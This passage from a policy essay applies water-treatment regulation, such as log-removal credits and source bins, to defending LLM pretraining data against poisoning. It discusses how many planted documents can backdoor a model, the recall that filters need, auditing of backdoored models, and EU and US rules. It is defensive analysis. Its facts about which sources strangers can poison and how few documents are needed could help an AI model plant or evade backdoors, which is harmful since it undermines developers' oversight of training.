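The row on the amount of text reflects how short comments are. The comments Graf and colleagues simulated averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If only the total amount of planted text matters, it would take about 8,400 comments to have the same effect as 250 documents. Nobody has tested this, so a cautious regulator would count each comment as a full document.

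In the row on replacement, the credit for ordinary cleaning falls from 1.4-log to about 0.3-log because the new pages also contain poison. A rule would therefore have to base the credit on what the developer does after cleaning.

A tenfold error in the number of planted pages changes the requirement by one log, and regulators know less about this number than any other. A developer cannot measure its source as a water utility can, so the figure of 100,000 planted pages has to be a planning assumption, like California's figures for worst-case sewage.

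The harmful count is known only for simple behaviours. A harder behaviour may take far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for example, the rare-string backdoor hardly worked with 50,000 poisoned documents. If the harmful count were 500,000 documents, 50,000 could remain, and ordinary cleaning would meet the requirement without a poison filter. But an attacker can choose the easier behaviour, so a rule has to be strict enough for the lowest harmful count anyone has demonstrated. Planted opinions may need a limit on their share of the text about a subject, and nobody has established a safe share.

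The 1.4-log and 2.2-log reductions may not add up to a 3.6-log reduction, so testers should first run the test documents through ordinary cleaning and then measure the filter's recall on those that remain.

No published text filter has shown a recall of 99.4% except against crude poison, so a regulator who required that recall for every kind of poison would be requiring a filter that does not yet exist. Reducing the amount of poison that comes in may be easier. If a developer took only a tenth as much text from risky pages, a filter with a recall of 93.7% could meet the same target, provided the developer did not replace the missing text with equally risky text.

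### Sorting sources by who can change them

LT2, an EPA drinking-water rule, sorts water treatment plants into bins by how much *Cryptosporidium* is measured in their source water. A rule for training data would have to sort the data by who could have changed the text before the developer copied it. The table sketches four bins. Its numbers of planted documents are assumptions chosen to show the method.

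| Bin | Who could change the text | Example | Assumed planted documents | Removal required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Named staff of an identified publisher | A licensed archive with signed files | 100 | 1.2-log |
| 2 | Registered contributors whose edits others review | A Wikipedia snapshot | 1,000 | 2.2-log |
| 3 | The long-standing owner of a site with no outside posting | A university's web pages | 10,000 | 3.2-log |
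| 4 | Anyone, or people the developer cannot identify | Pages with open comments, recently sold domains | 100,000 | 4.2-log |

The requirement for Bin 4 is stricter than the 3.6-log in the earlier example because all four bins share the allowance of 25 poison documents. Each water plant treats its own source for its own customers, but a model is trained on text from all four bins, so each bin may contribute only about six poison documents. If ordinary cleaning provides 1.4-log removal, the poison filter for Bin 4 would need a recall of 99.84%, which would take about 1,900 test documents to prove.

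The credit given to a barrier would depend on the bin. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and trusted editors corrected it, Carlini and colleagues' estimate would justify a 0.7-log credit in Bin 2, and other barriers would have to provide the remaining 1.5-log. Ordinary cleaning filters should get little credit in Bins 1 and 2 without new tests, because they select for well-written text and would probably pass most of what these sources contain.

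Developers would put sources they cannot classify into Bin 4. LT2 has a similar default, since a utility can skip source testing if it installs the maximum treatment. Developers would also have to reclassify their sources for each new crawl, because a domain can change hands between snapshots.

The bins classify sources by what strangers can do to them, not by whether their owners are honest, so a state propaganda agency with named staff and signed files would qualify for Bin 1. A regulator worried about planted opinions would need a separate rule, such as a cap on the share of text about a subject that may come from one publisher or from copies of its articles.

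### What a regulator could measure now

Four quantities are measurable with existing methods. The limits in the second column are illustrations.

| Quantity | Possible limit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of licensed or archived files whose hashes match the publisher's | At least 99.9% | Indicator: whether anyone altered the files after publication |
| Share of text from pages with open posting | At most 1% | Indicator: how much opportunity strangers had |
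| Recall on planted test documents | At least 99.4%, with 95% confidence | The filter's performance on the kinds of poison tested |
| Auditors' error rates on models with known backdoors and on clean models | At most 10% missed and 5% false alarms | The audit's performance on the kinds of backdoor tested |

The first two are indicators, like turbidity. Neither would reveal poison that a publisher or site owner put there, but both are worth recording because a sudden change could show that something has gone wrong with a source. A developer could measure the second by searching stored page code, as Graf and colleagues did.

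The other two measure a barrier directly, although only against known attacks. For the audit limit, an auditor who found every backdoor in 29 models with planted backdoors would show with 95% confidence a miss rate of at most 10%. Showing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% would take another 59 clean models with no false alarms. Researchers already build test sets on this scale, such as the 56 models in AuditBench, but they plant the hidden behaviours by fine-tuning. Pretraining dozens of poisoned models would cost far more, so for now the error rates would apply to fine-tuned backdoors and perhaps not to those from pretraining.

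### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act names data poisoning in Article 15, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, part of an online guide to the Act, requires technical measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data. It also allows developers to make systems robust through redundancy, such as backup plans.

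The article sets no maximum amount of poison and no minimum recall. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, and developers to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. A future standard could have developers state a tested recall in the same way.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them by amending the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay is meant to give the EU's standards committee time to publish standards for compliance. If those standards include challenge tests for data filters,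 Article 15 could work as a treatment technique. Otherwise, each developer has to decide what is appropriate.

Article 15 also applies to pretraining only indirectly, through the high-risk systems that companies build on a pretrained model. The Act regulates the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models separately, under Article 55. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out what companies that sign the code will do about these models.

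In the one line of the code that concerns poisoning, signatories commit to reducing the risk of sabotage by "checking training data for indications of tampering". The line appears in an appendix on insider threats, which include employees, contractors and the models themselves. A developer could therefore read the commitment as covering only tampering with data it already stores, and not a poisoned comment that a stranger posts on a public website. Even on a broader reading, the code doesn't specify how to check the data or how well the check must perform.

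This chapter applies to few companies. Its drafters assumed about 5 to 15, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training, and pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took roughly a tenth of that. The threshold therefore excludes the developer of one of the best-documented corpora, while a company above it may publish almost nothing about its data.

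### Voluntary guidance and pledges in the United States

The US has no comparable law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks, including poisoning, and defences. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. It gives developers and auditors common terms, which a later standard would need.

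Vassilev, the lead author, warns in slides that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can cause failures. The warning is sound, but 0.001% would make a poor limit. In a corpus of 9.7 billion documents, it would allow 97,000 poisoned documents, nearly 400 times the 250 that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

The newest commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

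- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

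This account does not include data poisoning among the risks, although monitoring of alignment during training could cover it. The layers also resemble a multi-barrier system less than they may seem to, because three of the four check the first and remove nothing themselves. A risk that the internal controls leave out may therefore get past all four.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed that each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

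Because the standards are internal, a company could include a recall test for its data filters without waiting for a law, but it could also leave out poisoning and still meet the deadline. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

### What developers disclose

An outsider can check a barrier only if its operator publishes enough about it. The Allen Institute for AI released the data and code behind Olmo 3, so Graf and colleagues could measure how many planted comments get through its cleaning. The JoyAI-LLM Flash and TildeOpen teams describe their filters and exclusions, but to learn how much poison these remove, readers would also need the results of a challenge test or the means to run one.

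The EU code would give regulators more information than the public. Companies that sign it send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report describes the training data in general terms and covers all security measures. If a company departs from a measure listed in the code, such as the check for tampering, it must justify the alternative. The company can send the report over a secure private channel, so customers and researchers may never see the full version.

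A developer could make a short, useful disclosure about poisoning without revealing its training data. It might report the share of training text in each risk bin, the recall of each filter on each kind of test document, and whether it replaced the discarded pages.

### Inspection, compliance and public notice

Water rules work because utilities have to report to someone who can act. EPA's LT2 rule requires approved laboratories for source-water tests and provides for reporting, public notification and on-site inspections (sanitary surveys). Reports are also frequent. Utilities must meet turbidity limits every month, and California's direct reuse plants must report a serious failure within an hour.

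A monthly check would suit pretraining badly. A water plant runs continuously and can fix a fault before treating the next day's water, whereas a developer assembles a corpus and then trains on it for weeks. The best time to inspect the corpus is after cleaning and before training, when a bad source is easy to remove. Under the EU code, the AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, and sometimes up to 15 business days later. By then, the developer may have to retrain the model to undo the effects of poisoned data.

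The code does require signatories to update the report when they have reason to believe that it no longer justifies accepting the model's risks, for instance after a serious incident or a near miss. They must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. A backdoor that a developer found before anyone used it would probably count as a near miss. For incidents that cause serious harm, signatories must also supply an analysis of the causes. These reports go to authorities, whereas a boil-water notice goes to the people at risk. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to warn every company that has built a product on the model.

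In the EU, the AI Office would enforce limits on general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities would enforce them on high-risk systems. Their powers began on 2 August 2026, but in practice they depend on whether each country has set up its authority, as Data Protection Report notes. In the US, the outside auditors under the accord will work for the companies they assess. Large customers could fill part of the gap by refusing to buy models that come without test results for their data filters.

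### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

The cost of testing depends mostly on which barrier a rule covers. Running 500 planted documents through a filter costs almost nothing, and in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtering a whole corpus for a topic took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Checking whether the documents that get through affect a model is far more expensive because someone has to train one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that if assessments cost too much for smaller developers, part of the market will go unchecked. Desai's company sells such assessments, so it has an interest in demand for them but little interest in keeping prices low.

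Water regulators faced the same problem with small utilities. Under LT2, a filtered system serving fewer than 10,000 people first tests its source for the bacterium *E. coli* for a year, and has to test for *Cryptosporidium* only if *E. coli* exceeds a set level. A small AI developer could similarly start by measuring how much of its text comes from Bin 4, and have to run the full set of challenge tests only above a certain amount. The threshold should be a number of documents rather than a percentage, since a few hundred may be enough to create a backdoor.

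Deciding who may see the test documents is harder. If a regulator publishes them, attackers learn what the filters look for, and developers can tune their filters to pass the test. If nobody outside the company sees them, a good result proves little. A regulator could instead keep a confidential collection, give each developer a fresh sample once its filter is final, and publish only the results. The EU code offers a precedent for confidential access because it requires outside evaluators to agree to protect commercial information. But a collection used by many companies would be a valuable target for theft, and the regulator would have to replace it regularly.

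The most serious objection is that a passed test may make people less careful. The turbidity rules in force in 1993 did not prevent the Milwaukee outbreak, and three government inspections in the 1990s missed the false chlorine records at Walkerton. Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might assess controls its own firm helped design, or examine so few controls that customers would be wrong to treat the result as approval of the whole model, though some might do so.

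Desai recommends that audit reports include their scope, methods and limits. For a data filter, the report would list the kinds of poison tested beside the score. A buyer who reads "Caught 500 of 500 documents with a fixed trigger phrase; planted claims not tested" has a reason to ask about planted claims, and would not learn of that gap from "99.4% effective against poisoning".
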